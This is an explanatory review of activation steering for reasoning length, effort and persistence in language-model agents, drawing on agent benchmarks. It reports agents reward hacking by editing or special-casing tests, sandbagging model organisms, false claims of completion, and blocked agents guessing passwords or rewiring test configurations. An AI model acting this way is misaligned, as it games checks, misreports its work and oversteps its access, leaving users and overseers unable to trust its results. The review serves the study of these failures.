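# Activation steering of effort and persistence in model agents

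## What is activation steering, and what would it mean for an agent to try harder?

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves without retraining it. Researchers find a vector associated with a behaviour, such as flattering the user or refusing a request, and add it to the model's internal state as the model runs. The weights don't change, so the old behaviour returns when the vector is no longer added. Much of this work has aimed to change the tone or content of a single answer. A newer question is whether steering can also change how an agent works through a long task: how much it thinks, whether it keeps going when things fail, and how carefully it checks the result.

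Suppose a coding agent trying to fix a bug has edited the code and run the tests five times, and the tests have failed each time. It could try another similar edit, or discard its diagnosis and start from a different one. It could also report that it can't find a fix, rewrite the tests so that anything passes, or just stop, perhaps with a note that the work is done.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tests agents in this kind of situation. It alters the tests in ordinary coding tasks to contradict the written specification, so that no honest fix can pass, and gives each agent up to ten submissions with feedback on the failures. When agents were also given a phrase they could use to hand the task to a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of tasks dropped from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The sixth move therefore depends partly on what other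 ways the agent has to end the task, even without any change to the model's internals.

### Where the vector goes

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) defines an agent as a model that directs its own process and use of tools. The agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating this loop until it finishes or needs a human. Steering acts only on the model, not on the harness around it, which consists of the instructions and limits the model operates under, such as a cap of ten submissions.

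The model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Test output comes back as tokens too, so by the sixth attempt the model is also reading the record of five failures. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, worked with small open models of typical dimensions. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, and Qwen2.5 7B has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per token.

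This running list is the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds the outputs of two blocks to it (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*). The attention block fetches information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model uses the stream to choose the next token, so editing the stream changes what the model does, as *VIAS* (2026) notes. Because the layers add to the stream and don't overwrite it, someone can add their own vector partway through the model, and every later layer will read it along with the rest.

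### Building a direction and adding it

To get a vector for persistence, one could write pairs of short stories. In the "high" story a repair fails and the mechanic tries again; in the "low" story the same repair fails and the mechanic goes home. Run both sets through the model, record the residual stream at one layer, and average each set. The direction is the difference between the averages:

v = mean(high) − mean(low)

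To steer, add it to the stream h at the chosen layer as the model generates its tokens:

h′ = h + a·v

The number a is the dose. A positive dose pushes the stream toward the high stories and a negative one pushes it away.

This example uses made-up numbers, with three per token instead of thousands. Two high stories give (2, 1, 4) and (4, 1, 2), which average to (3, 1, 3). Two low stories give (0, 1, 1) and (2, −1, 1), which average to (1, 0, 1). Subtracting the low average from the high one gives v = (2, 1, 2), a vector of length 3. Suppose the stream for some token mid-task is h = (8, 4, −8), which has length 12. A dose of +1 changes it to (10, 5, −6), and a dose of −1 changes it to (6, 3, −10).

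This method grew out of a simpler one. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes both. The simpler method, Activation Addition, subtracts one prompt's activations from another's and adds the result at a single token position. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) averages the differences over many pairs and adds the resulting vector at every position during generation. Raj built CAA directions for seven behaviours, using between 204 and 900 examples for each. Using many examples helps because the two texts in any pair also differ in unintended ways, and averaging cancels out those differences.

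Averaging doesn't remove differences that recur in every pair. If the stories about quitting are also gloomier, v will contain gloom. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Breaking Bad* when they built a direction for a task going badly. They had models write 1,774 short narratives about 50 everyday tasks, and told them not to state outright how the task was going or use emotional words. Otherwise the vector might have detected sadness or words like "failed" instead.

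The choice of which tokens' activations to average also matters. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, varied only this choice on three models and kept the steering step fixed. Steering with directions from the last token of a prompt, just before the model answers, succeeded 48% of the time on average, compared with 20% for directions averaged over finished answers that already showed the behaviour. Their explanation is that the useful signal lies in what the model is about to do. They tested behaviours such as mentioning dogs or writing with emojis, so it is only a guess that the same holds for persistence, but the result suggests taking activations from just before someone tries again.

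### Two units for the dose

Doses are commonly measured in one of two units. The first is the number of copies of v added, so a dose of +1 in the example meant one copy. *Steering Awareness* (2025) uses this unit with raw vectors, whose length depends on the texts that produced them. The second is the length of the added vector as a fraction of the length (the norm) of h. In the example, v has length 3 and h has length 12, so one copy of v is a dose of 0.25. At another layer, where h might have length 60, the same copy would be a dose of 0.05 and would probably do much less.

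Raj reports both numbers for this reason. The coefficient α counts copies of the vector, after a rescaling that gives all directions at a layer the same length. The second number, η, puts the push on a scale that carries over between layers and models:

η = |α| × (length of v) ÷ (typical length of h at that layer)

Papers define steering strength differently, even when they use the same symbol. In Raj's paper, an α of 0.25 adds 0.25v to the residual stream. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues define α as a fraction of the stream's norm, so the same value adds a vector a quarter as long as the stream itself. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales the added vector to each token's own norm, while Raj's η uses an average norm over many tokens. Comparing steering strengths across papers therefore requires converting them to the same scale.

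### Reading a direction and pushing it

The same vector can also measure how far the stream already points along v. To calculate this, we multiply the matching entries of h and v, add the products, and divide by the length of v. For h = (8, 4, −8), the sum is 16 + 4 − 16 = 4, and 4 ÷ 3 is about 1.3, or 11% of the length of h. This is the simplest kind of probe. More generally, a probe is a small classifier or regression that predicts a property, such as whether the agent is about to cheat, from the model's activations.

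Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues used their direction this way in a case much like the one above. They showed models a failing test log, followed by a sentence saying that the fix had now failed for the Nth time and that the test run had taken M seconds. The reading rose with N and leveled off at around ten failures. Raising M produced no comparable rise, so the reading was responding to failures and not just to large numbers.

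An accurate probe reading doesn't show that the model uses the information being read. As Zhang and colleagues write, "Decodability is not causality". A probe might be able to read the failure count from the residual stream only because the count is in the text, even if it doesn't affect what the agent does next. Something like this may be true of GPT-OSS-20B, one of the three models in *Breaking Bad*. On one set of coding problems, its reading was high in runs that failed, whether or not the agent went on to cheat.

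Steering tests whether a direction causes a behaviour. Researchers keep the task and prompt the same, move the residual stream along v, and check whether the behaviour changes. In Qwen3.6-27B, subtracting the direction made the agent keep submitting honest fixes for longer, and adding it made the agent cheat sooner. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) likewise uses directions for character traits both to monitor a model and to check, by injecting them, that they drive the trait. It also found that steering against a bad trait could make the model less capable overall. Because steering can change behaviour by damaging the model, these experiments need controls, such as a random vector of the same length.

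Steering can also be much stronger than the changes that occur in a model on their own. In the ten turns before Qwen cheated, the reading rose without steering from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the norm. The moderate steering dose in the same paper was 25%, roughly ten times that rise. The effect of such a large change doesn't by itself establish that the model's own, much smaller changes work the same way.

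Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to rewrite the residual stream as a much longer list, typically 16 to 128 times as long, in which almost every entry is zero. Each entry is a feature with its own direction in the stream, and many features match something a person can name. Researchers can choose a feature to steer with and check what activates it, whereas a difference of averages between contrasting texts may include many unrelated things. But Zhang and colleagues point out that SAEs take a lot of compute to train across many layers, and that errors in the rewriting can change the model's normal behaviour.

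### Effort, persistence and thoroughness

"Trying harder" combines effort, persistence and thoroughness, which can vary separately in an agent. Effort is how much work the agent does on a task, which researchers can measure by counting reasoning tokens, tool calls or turns. Persistence is how long it keeps making legitimate attempts after failures. Thoroughness is how much of the task it covers and checks before it declares the work done. All three differ from ability, which is what the model can do at its best, and from success, which is whether the task gets done.

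The invented pairs of runs below, all on the same bug, change one of the five at a time.

| What differs | First run | Second run | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 4,000 reasoning tokens | 12,000 reasoning tokens | Three honest attempts, the same checks, the same model; both runs fail |
| Persistence | Two honest attempts of 6,000 tokens each | Six honest attempts of 2,000 tokens each | 12,000 tokens in total, the same checks, the same model; both runs fail |
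| Thoroughness | The last two tool calls rerun one test | The last two tool calls run the full test suite and open the code that depends on the fix | Tokens, tool calls, attempts and model; both fixes are right |
| Ability | A model that could not fix this bug under any conditions | A model that would fix it with better instructions | Tokens, attempts and checks; both runs fail |
| Success | The third guess at the cause happens to be right | The third guess happens to be wrong | Tokens, attempts, checks and model |

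In real runs, more attempts usually use more tokens, and extra checking sometimes turns a failure into a success, so a study that reports only the success rate can't show which of these changed. Limits in the harness also cap measures of persistence. If the harness allows ten submissions, an agent that uses all ten might otherwise have made thirty. More persistence is also not always better. On an ImpossibleBench task, the agent should notice the contradiction and report it, and if it makes ten honest attempts, most of them are wasted. Agents stop too early on some tasks and continue too long on others.

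"Effort" here means the number of tokens, calls and turns an agent uses, and doesn't imply that the agent feels exertion. Likewise, researchers use the label "persistence direction" for a vector that, if it works, changes how many honest attempts an agent makes.

### Sandbagging and reward hacking

An agent can also do badly on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes sandbagging as strategic underperformance during evaluations. Developers use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a model that hides an ability could end up with safeguards that are too weak.

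Sandbagging looks like incompetence from the outside. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) uses statistical tests on behaviour alone to try to tell the two apart. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) instead built models whose hidden ability they could check, by training them to underperform unless a password appeared in the prompt. To count as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password on at least one test, and the password could not contain any hint about how to do the task. Researchers use the term "model organism" for a model they have deliberately given a problem in order to study it. These model organisms are imperfect stand-ins because they underperform as a result of direct training rather than their own reasoning.

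Without a password, evaluators have to rely on elicitation, which is any method for bringing out a model's full ability, from better prompts to further training. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct demonstration restored the sandbaggers' scores but sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score after elicitation doesn't prove sandbagging. Effort isn't a reliable sign either, because an agent may stop early without sandbagging, and a sandbagging agent may use thousands of tokens on a plausible wrong answer.

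Reward hacking is a different failure, which Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes as pursuing a strategy that scores highly but isn't the intended behaviour. The agents in ImpossibleBench did this by editing the tests, by writing code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it, and by redefining "equals" so that every comparison came out true. An agent can reward hack without breaking a written rule. NIST, the US standards institute, holds that an evaluation's validity depends on whether the solution violates the evaluator's intent.

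Reward hacking can also take a lot of work. Rogero reports that when developers closed off one route to leaked answers, agents often looked for another, and that in July 2026 OpenAI models attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on their tests. A raw count of turns would score all of this as high effort. Persistence therefore has to count only legitimate attempts, and giving up has to include taking a forbidden shortcut as well as stopping or handing the task over. By this measure, an agent that rewrites the test on its sixth turn is as persistent as one that reports on its sixth turn that it could not find a fix, though only the second gives the user a true account of the code.

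## How often do agents stop too early or carry on too long?

Agents often do both. On long tasks that can be done, many unfinished runs end because the agent stops with plenty of its budget left. Many agents also keep working until the budget is gone after an obstacle has made the task impossible.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which classifies agent failures, defines premature termination as stopping before the required end conditions hold, and a "termination miss" as continuing to act after producing the final answer. Both definitions assume that the agent can reach an answer. On an impossible task, the end conditions never hold, so the definitions, read literally, give the agent no right time to stop. Benchmark designers have therefore had to write their own rules for when an agent should stop.

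### Stopping with work left to do

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models as patient advocates in 47 simulated cases based on real ones. In one case, a woman's walker has broken beyond repair. The agent has to find out who pays for a new one, get a prescription, make sure the walker reaches her home and book a follow-up. It contacts insurers, clinics and suppliers, can take up to 150 actions, and closes the case by calling a tool named "finish". An automatic check confirmed that every case has a safe route to all its required outcomes, so calling "finish" before all of them are met counts as stopping too early.

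Of 1,974 runs, 1,053 were incomplete. In 744 of those (71%), the agent called finish before finishing the required work, while only 219 reached the action limit. Most of the agents that stopped early had done part of the job, and only 3% had carried out no operation. Reviewers found 717 closing summaries that clearly claimed the case was complete, but 233 of them came from incomplete runs.

These counts don't show whether the agents would have got any further by continuing. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence from 665 runs on AutoLab, a set of research-engineering tasks with time budgets of 2 to 12 hours. AutoLab keeps each run's best submission, so extra work can't lower the score. About 66% of runs were ended by the agent, at a median of 32% of the time budget. The researchers compared these with runs by the same model on the same task that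 had a similar score at that point but kept going. Those runs gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on average by the deadline. On a second benchmark, FrontierSWE, the gain was 7.2 points. The runs that continued may have differed in ways the matching missed, but many agents seem to have stopped when they could still have improved their scores. They tended to stop just after submitting work, whether or not it had raised their score.

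The older benchmark *NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a requirements document and an empty folder, and asked for a complete Python library with no limit on turns. It counted a run as "early termination" if the agent called finish in under 100 turns, and as "non-finish" if the agent never called finish because it stopped to wait for a user or hit a system timeout. Qwen3-Thinking terminated early on 49.0% of the 104 tasks and failed to finish on 46.2%. For GPT-5 the figures were 13.4% and 84.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 never terminated early and failed to finish on only 1.9%. Newer models have replaced all three, so the rates are dated, and the 100-turn threshold is arbitrary, since a small library might need only 60 turns. But separating the two endings is useful, because GPT-5 mostly stopped to ask whether it should go on, in a test where nobody would reply.

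Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, tested agents that move through simulated houses and see only a camera view. Agents should end each episode with a report on the state of the task, which the software compares with the true state of the house. Claude Sonnet 4 made false reports in 69.9% of its episodes and GPT-5.4 in 54.0%. InternVL3.5-38B ran out of steps without reporting ("no-report exhaustion") in 66.1% of its episodes, including some in which it had already reached the goal but kept moving around.

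Across the ten models that the study examined most closely, 65–88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress, not even moving closer to the target. The study suggests that the model may have misjudged the scene, or that it may report success as a default way to end the task, whatever it has seen. The behaviour alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Carrying on when the task is blocked

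*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark, ImpasseBench, from 102 solvable bug-fixing tasks by breaking the environment around them. In some runs the agent couldn't write to the source files, and in others a needed package was missing or the machine stopped responding. An agent can't repair these faults itself, though a person with the right access could. Like ImpossibleBench, ImpasseBench blocks the honest fix, but it puts the obstacle in the environment rather than in the tests.

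For each kind of fault, the researchers specified what an agent must see before it can conclude that it needs help. If the source folder is locked, for example, the agent must have had an edit refused and have either seen who owns the folder or failed to change its permissions. The first step at which a run meets this standard is t*. Over-persistence means continuing to make fruitless calls after t*. Premature handoff means stopping before t*, or before retrying a fault that would have cleared.

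Eight models reached t* in 98.6% of the blocked runs, after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls, and about a third of the runs used all 80 steps. The agents could have stopped honestly by submitting their work and marking it as unverified. Claude Haiku 4.5 used all 80 steps in 90% of blocked runs, while the two GPT-5.6 models never did.

Some of the extra calls were unsafe as well as wasteful. Gemini 3.5 Flash made at least one unsafe request in 18% of its blocked runs, usually by trying to guess a password. Every unsafe request the researchers detected in the paired blocked runs came after t*. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem on tasks that no agent could complete without breaking a documented constraint. Adding persistence raised the rate of violations from 29.2% to 58.3% across four models.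 The rate fell back to roughly its original level when a user questioned the basis for each action.

Agents also carry on after they have succeeded. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved every version of the code that agents wrote while fixing real software bugs, and later ran the hidden tests on each one. They define termination lag as the number of steps between the first correct version and the end of the run. In the successful runs of the two models they studied most fully, a median of 35–60% of the steps came after the first correct version. Around half or more of those steps were checks, which an agent has good reason to run when it can't see the hidden tests. But across all the settings reported, in 1–8% of the runs that reached a correct fix, later edits broke it and the agent handed in the broken version.

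A single model can make both kinds of error. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 100 of its 141 BABA-Bench runs incomplete and never used all 150 actions, although every case was solvable. On ImpasseBench, it used all 80 steps in 40% of the runs where it needed outside help. The tasks and harnesses differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the model's persistence seems poorly matched to the situation rather than too low or too high overall.

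### Why a run might be short

An agent can stop early for at least five reasons, and whether steering it to keep going would help depends on which one applies.

The model may have judged the work complete. The false completion claims in BABA-Bench fit this explanation. So does AutoLab, where Zheng and colleagues found that agents claimed completion in 87% of the cases where they chose to stop. But these claims are weak evidence of what the model had computed about the task, because many of the household agents claimed success after making no progress.

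The agent may also have found no route forward. Vasudevan and colleagues tested this by giving two models a verified list of steps for each case. Gemini 3.7 Flash then reached all the required outcomes in 97% of runs, up from 38%, and Muse Spark 1.2 in 98%, up from 52%. They conclude that the main difficulty is finding the route. That is probably right, but the list also shows the agent what it hasn't done yet, so it would help an agent that wrongly thought it was finished.

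A run may be short because the agent is waiting for a user, as GPT-5 was, or because the harness cut it off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lower when Ding and colleagues capped it at 50 turns, and its scores stopped improving only when the cap reached about 200. The model may also be withholding work it could do. None of these benchmarks tests for such sandbagging, which could produce the same short run and confident summary.

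The number of turns doesn't distinguish these causes. Qwen3-Thinking and GPT-5 averaged 70 and 78 turns on NL2Repo-Bench, but Qwen3-Thinking often declared the work finished, while GPT-5 usually waited for an answer.

In one run recorded in *Knowing When to Stop*, Gemini 3.5 Flash carried on too long before correctly reporting that it was blocked. It had to fix a bug in sqlparse, a Python library, but the source folder was read-only and belonged to the administrator account. The log shows that the agent had enough evidence of the barrier by step 12 but made 30 more calls. At step 43 of the 80 allowed, it asked for write access in a help request that named the folder's owner and listed its failed attempts to change the permissions. The step count alone shows only that the agent stopped about halfway, which could have happened for any of the reasons above.

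In the paired run, the same model attempted the same task without a tool for requesting help and continued for all 80 steps. At step 69 it tried to guess a password, and at step 74 it changed the test configuration so that the tests would run on substitute code. By turn count, this run would be almost twice as persistent as the other.

Longer runs don't reliably bring more success. In one *Done, But Not Sure* experiment, agents got feedback from the software when they were too far from an object or their path was blocked. Claude Sonnet 4's episodes grew from 6.8 to 10.8 steps on average, and its false reports fell by 23 percentage points. But its success rate rose by only 0.9 points, and more of its episodes ended without a report.

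### What steering would have to change

Steering should aim for persistence suited to the task, and training can overshoot that level. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents trained at horizons from 4K to 16K, and describes too little persistence at 4K, productive persistence around 12K, and too much at 16K. The 16K agent recovered best on tasks that called for recovery, but did worse on some tasks that the 8K agent could already solve. On one of these, it succeeded in 3 of 8 attempts, compared with 5 of 8 for the 8K agent, and its runs were nearly twice as long. Eight attempts is very few, but the failed runs on another such task show how too much persistence can hurt. The agent wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting flaw, and then broke the script or got stuck correcting it.

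A steering experiment would need to measure at least these four things:

- Honest attempts after failure. Repeats need separate treatment. When the machine had stopped responding for good, Claude Haiku 4.5 made 74 further calls on average and Kimi K2.5 made 71, but 79% of Kimi's calls exactly repeated an earlier one, compared with 6% of Haiku's. Even calls that differ in wording may be the same idea again.
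- Open requirements at finish, meaning how many required outcomes the agent has left undone when it declares the work complete. BABA-Bench can count these because it fixes the outcomes in advance.
- Checks run before finishing, and whether they could have caught an error. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, gave every run a final stage for reviewing its own report. Across 800 runs, they still found that agents commonly failed to compare what they had written with what they had found.
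- Correct reports of impossibility. On blocked tasks this is the share of runs that end by naming the real barrier. Solvable tasks are needed too, to count how often the agent reports a barrier that isn't there or would have cleared on a retry.

Studies need to test the same dose on both solvable and blocked tasks. A direction that only makes an agent continue would probably reduce early finishes on BABA-Bench and increase fruitless calls on ImpasseBench, so a study that used only one of these benchmarks would report a clear success or a clear failure, depending on which it used.

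A simpler alternative to steering is to let agents ask a human for help. When ImpasseBench gave agents a tool for this, with instructions on when to use it, the average number of calls after t* fell from 38.9 to 17.5, and the share of runs that hit the limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. On unbroken tasks, the agents solved about as many bugs as before (61.3% against 60.8%). However, in ten of 816 runs with a brief machine fault, the agent asked for help and handed in nothing, though the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. Qwen3-Coder-30B also mostly ignored the tool, so a method that works on the model itself may still help.

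## Can steering change how long a model thinks?

Steering can change how long a model thinks, at least on mathematics, science and coding questions. In several small open models, adding a direction to the model's activations makes the reasoning longer and subtracting it makes the reasoning shorter, sometimes by thousands of tokens. Heavy shortening nearly always lowers accuracy, while lengthening usually raises it by a percentage point or two and sometimes only adds repetition.

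The experiments below count reasoning tokens, mostly in reasoning models, which write out their working between two markers before they answer. Nearly all use one self-contained question and give the model no tools, so the model never sees a failed test or has to decide whether to try again. A direction that lengthens the working on a maths problem might have no effect on an agent that has already failed five times to fix a bug.

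### Predicting the length in advance

Reasoning models tend to write more on harder problems. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (Sheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the length of a model's reasoning is set before it writes the first reasoning token. The experiments mainly used QwQ-32B and four distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which are smaller models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

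Researchers recorded the residual stream at the marker that opens the reasoning for each problem in MATH, a dataset with five difficulty levels. They then let the model answer, counted its reasoning tokens, and trained a linear probe to predict the count from the recorded activations. On the 10% of problems held out of training, predicted and actual counts had a correlation above 0.8 across the models, and later layers gave better predictions.

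A probe that detected only a problem's difficulty would predict reasoning length well, because harder problems take longer. Sheng and colleagues' probe therefore doesn't quite support their conclusion that the models plan the length of their reasoning. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) describes a similar shortcut. Early activations predicted reasoning length well on two tasks where it grows with the length of the input, but the correlations were unstable and often low on most other tasks. In one of those tasks, reasoning length depends on the path between two points in a graph, which the model can't easily estimate in advance.

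### Adding and subtracting the direction

Sheng and colleagues used steering to test this more directly. They averaged the activations at the opening marker for each difficulty level, then subtracted the level 1 average from each of the other four. The four resulting vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means identical directions). The vectors for harder levels were longer. The researchers averaged the four into one vector, multiplied it by a strength λ between −0.2 and +0.2, and added the result at every layer and every token.

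Negative doses shortened the reasoning but left the final answer, which comes after the closing marker, about as long as before. A vector that made the model terse in general would probably have shortened both.

These are the results for the distilled 32B model on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, and on the LiveCodeBench task of working out what a piece of code does when it runs:

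| Dose (λ) | GPQA: reasoning tokens | GPQA: accuracy | Code execution: reasoning tokens | Code execution: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 266 | 17.4% | 231 | 52.1% |
| −0.1 | 1,613 | 19.1% | 502 | 58.5% |
| 0 | 5,881 | 55.8% | 1,202 | 79.5% |
| +0.1 | 6,810 | 59.8% | 2,318 | 90.0% |
| +0.2 | 7,274 | 54.3% | 3,466 | 86.0% |

The large gain on code execution came with roughly twice as many tokens. On both tests, the highest steering strength gave longer reasoning but lower accuracy than +0.1. Less thinking doesn't explain the low GPQA scores. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so a model at 17% must often be failing to give a readable answer. The experiments had no random-vector control, so it isn't clear how much of these effects came from disturbing the activations rather than from the particular vector.

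On three maths benchmarks, moderate positive steering raised average accuracy by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The largest single gain was on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition, where the 14B model's accuracy rose from 61.3% to 67.1%. With eight attempts per problem, that is 14 more correct answers out of 240. If the researchers chose the steering strength by looking at results on the same problems, some of that gain comes from selection bias.

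Two of the models behaved differently on some tests. For the 14B model on GPQA, a steering strength of +0.2 should have lengthened the reasoning but shortened it from 6,366 tokens to 5,137. The 1.5B model did better on code execution when it wrote less. At −0.2 its accuracy rose from 8.7% to 26.3%, and at +0.2 it wrote 10,482 tokens on average and got almost everything wrong. Sheng and colleagues found that, in its long responses, the model tended to lose track of the instructions and sometimes reached the length limit before answering.

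The direction seems to work partly through the closing marker. Positive doses lower the marker's score as a possible next token, so the reasoning continues. To check whether that was the whole effect, the researchers multiplied the marker's score directly. In the 7B model, doubling it cut the reasoning from 3,393 tokens to 1,013, but the model then kept working for another 5,795 tokens in its final answer, and accuracy fell from 92% to 56%. Multiplying by 0.8 produced 11,309 reasoning tokens and no correct answers. They conclude that steering does more than delay the marker. This may be right, but multiplying a score is a much cruder change than the shift from steering. They also report that positive doses raise the scores of words such as "Wait", but the changes for "Wait" are smaller than one ten-millionth, far too small to matter.

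### Building a direction from the reasoning itself

Subtracting activations on easy problems from those on hard ones gives a direction that also captures other differences between the problems, such as topic. Sun, Yan and Weng (2025), in *ThinkEdit*, grouped responses by length instead. They ran distilled models on 1,000 grade-school problems from GSM8K and kept the responses with more than 1,000 reasoning tokens or fewer than 100. They then averaged the activations over all the reasoning tokens in each group and subtracted the short group's average from the long group's. Their direction therefore comes from activations during reasoning, whereas Sheng and colleagues used activations from before reasoning starts. The long and short groups still contain different problems, so differences such as topic could still affect the direction.

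They steered three models by up to 0.08 times this difference at every layer. On 200 GSM8K problems, lengthening the models' thinking raised the 8B model's accuracy by about 10 points and lowered the 1.5B model's by about as much. On 140 of the hardest MATH problems, shortening it lowered accuracy for all three models, while lengthening it had no clear benefit and often lowered accuracy when taken too far.

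Sun and colleagues then used the same direction to edit the weights permanently, which is no longer activation steering. They found the 2% of attention heads (the separate units within an attention block) that pushed hardest towards short reasoning, and removed the short-reasoning component from their output. The 8B model's accuracy on the full GSM8K test rose from 82.3% to 89.0%, though its average reasoning length across the benchmarks grew by only 3.6%. The 1.5B model went from 79.2% to 83.3% while writing 6.7% less. The edit mostly lengthened the shortest responses, and the models seem to have improved because they stopped rushing a few problems, not because they worked longer on all of them. On the hardest MATH problems, the edit changed accuracy by less than a point in either direction.

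Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, compared more closely matched responses. They noticed that one distilled model's shortest responses tended to begin with "To" or "First", and its longest with "Okay" or "Alright". Starting the reasoning with "To" makes such a model answer quickly, so they could collect a fast and a slow response to the same problem. They kept about 6,000 pairs in which both answers were correct. From each pair, they took the first two steps of the fast response and cut the slow one to about the same length.

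Each pair therefore shares its question, its outcome and roughly its position in the text. Cutting the responses early also removes any sign that the reasoning is about to end, which could have turned the vector into a stop signal. The researchers took the activations at the last token of each excerpt, computed the difference within each pair, and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which those differences vary most. Positive doses steer the model towards fast thinking, so slowing it down requires a negative dose.

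Averaged over four models and four benchmarks, a dose of −4 raised accuracy by 1.5 points and −6 raised it by 1.2, so the extra tokens at −6 brought no further gain. Speeding up lowered accuracy by much more than slowing down raised it. At +16, the distilled 32B model's reasoning on AIME 2024 shrank from 10,680 tokens to 1,784, and its accuracy fell from 69.2% to 21.7%. QwQ-32B at the same dose still wrote 11,299 tokens and scored 71.2%, down from 76.7%. A dose's effect on one model is therefore a poor guide to its effect on another, even when both have the same number of layers, as these two do.

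The average gains may be small partly because extra reasoning helps on only some questions. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared responses of different lengths to the same questions. Length made the most difference on questions that the model got right only some of the time, where very short and very long responses were less accurate than those in between. At almost any length, the model got easy questions right and the hardest ones wrong.

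Lin and colleagues also varied the steering strength within a response. They estimated each token's difficulty by comparing the predictions of early layers with those of the last layer, then slowed the model when the disagreement jumped and sped it up otherwise. This raised average accuracy by 1.3 points and cut token use by 8.6%. When the 7B model instead switched between fast and slow at random on AIME 2024, it used 14,505 tokens and scored 52.5%, the same as without steering. The difficulty-based version used 10,851 tokens and scored 53.8%. The accuracy gap is only three answers out of 240, but the token saving is about 25%.

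### Steering particular habits

Some kinds of thinking help an agent more than others. For example, dropping a wrong diagnosis helps more than defending it at greater length. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, looked for activation directions behind specific reasoning behaviours, including backtracking (abandoning the current approach for another), expressing uncertainty and testing an idea on an example.

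They gave distilled R1 models 500 tasks of ten kinds, from probability to lateral thinking, and had GPT-4o label each passage of the reasoning by behaviour. To get a direction for each behaviour, they averaged the activations over the passages that showed it and subtracted the average over the whole dataset. They included the token just before each passage to capture the model's switch to the new behaviour. Ye and colleagues also got better directions from activations just before a behaviour.

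The researchers rescaled each vector to the length of the average activation at its layer and tested it on 50 new tasks in three models. Adding the vectors increased the share of tokens that GPT-4o labelled as backtracking, uncertainty or example testing, and subtracting them reduced it. Most of the vectors were distinct, though those for uncertainty and backtracking partly overlapped.

Venhoff and colleagues measured the effect of steering using GPT-4o's labels on passages of text, and they acknowledge that it sometimes mislabelled them. In their worked example, a riddle whose answer is "a map", a sentence that starts "Wait, perhaps it refers to something that…" is labelled as backtracking. A model could write more such sentences without changing its approach. The study also didn't measure whether steering led to more correct answers. A stricter test would be possible in an agent, because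 a real change of approach should show up in its next edit or tool call.

Confidence also seems to affect how long a model thinks. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that adding a confidence direction shortened responses by 8.4% to 20.0%, with a slight loss of accuracy. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering recovered some of the lost accuracy. Subtracting the direction after the model had proposed an answer partway through its reasoning added 2,511 tokens on average, compared with 370 after its final proposed answer. This could be relevant to agents that declare unfinished work complete, if the same direction controls that decision.

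### When more tokens aren't more work

Sun and colleagues show three versions of an answer to a question about what percentage of a dance class took hip-hop. The version steered to be shorter sets out the steps and reaches 60%. The version steered to be longer also reaches 60%, then gets the same result again by other methods. Measured in tokens, this is much more effort, but the extra work is unlikely to change the answer. On a harder problem, a second method might have caught a mistake.

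*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) separates the effect of a reasoning trace's length from that of its content. In ordinary samples from one Qwen model, longer traces were more often wrong (a correlation of −0.25 between length and accuracy), because the model wrote more when it was struggling. Among traces that followed the same plan and differed only in how fully they spelled it out, the link between length and accuracy almost vanished. On the MATH-500 benchmark, the difference was half a percentage point. When longer traces did better, the extra tokens were more likely to be used for checking.

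At worst, the extra tokens are the same text repeated in a loop. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found that reasoning models get stuck in such loops when sampling involves little randomness. Smaller models looped more than larger ones in the same family, distilled models looped far more than the models they learned from, and harder problems usually caused more looping. Most of these steering experiments used small distilled models. Sheng and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both sampled with moderate randomness, which reduces the risk, but Venhoff and colleagues always took the most probable token. Filtering out repeated text doesn't fully solve the problem, since *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found that models start repeating ideas before they repeat words.

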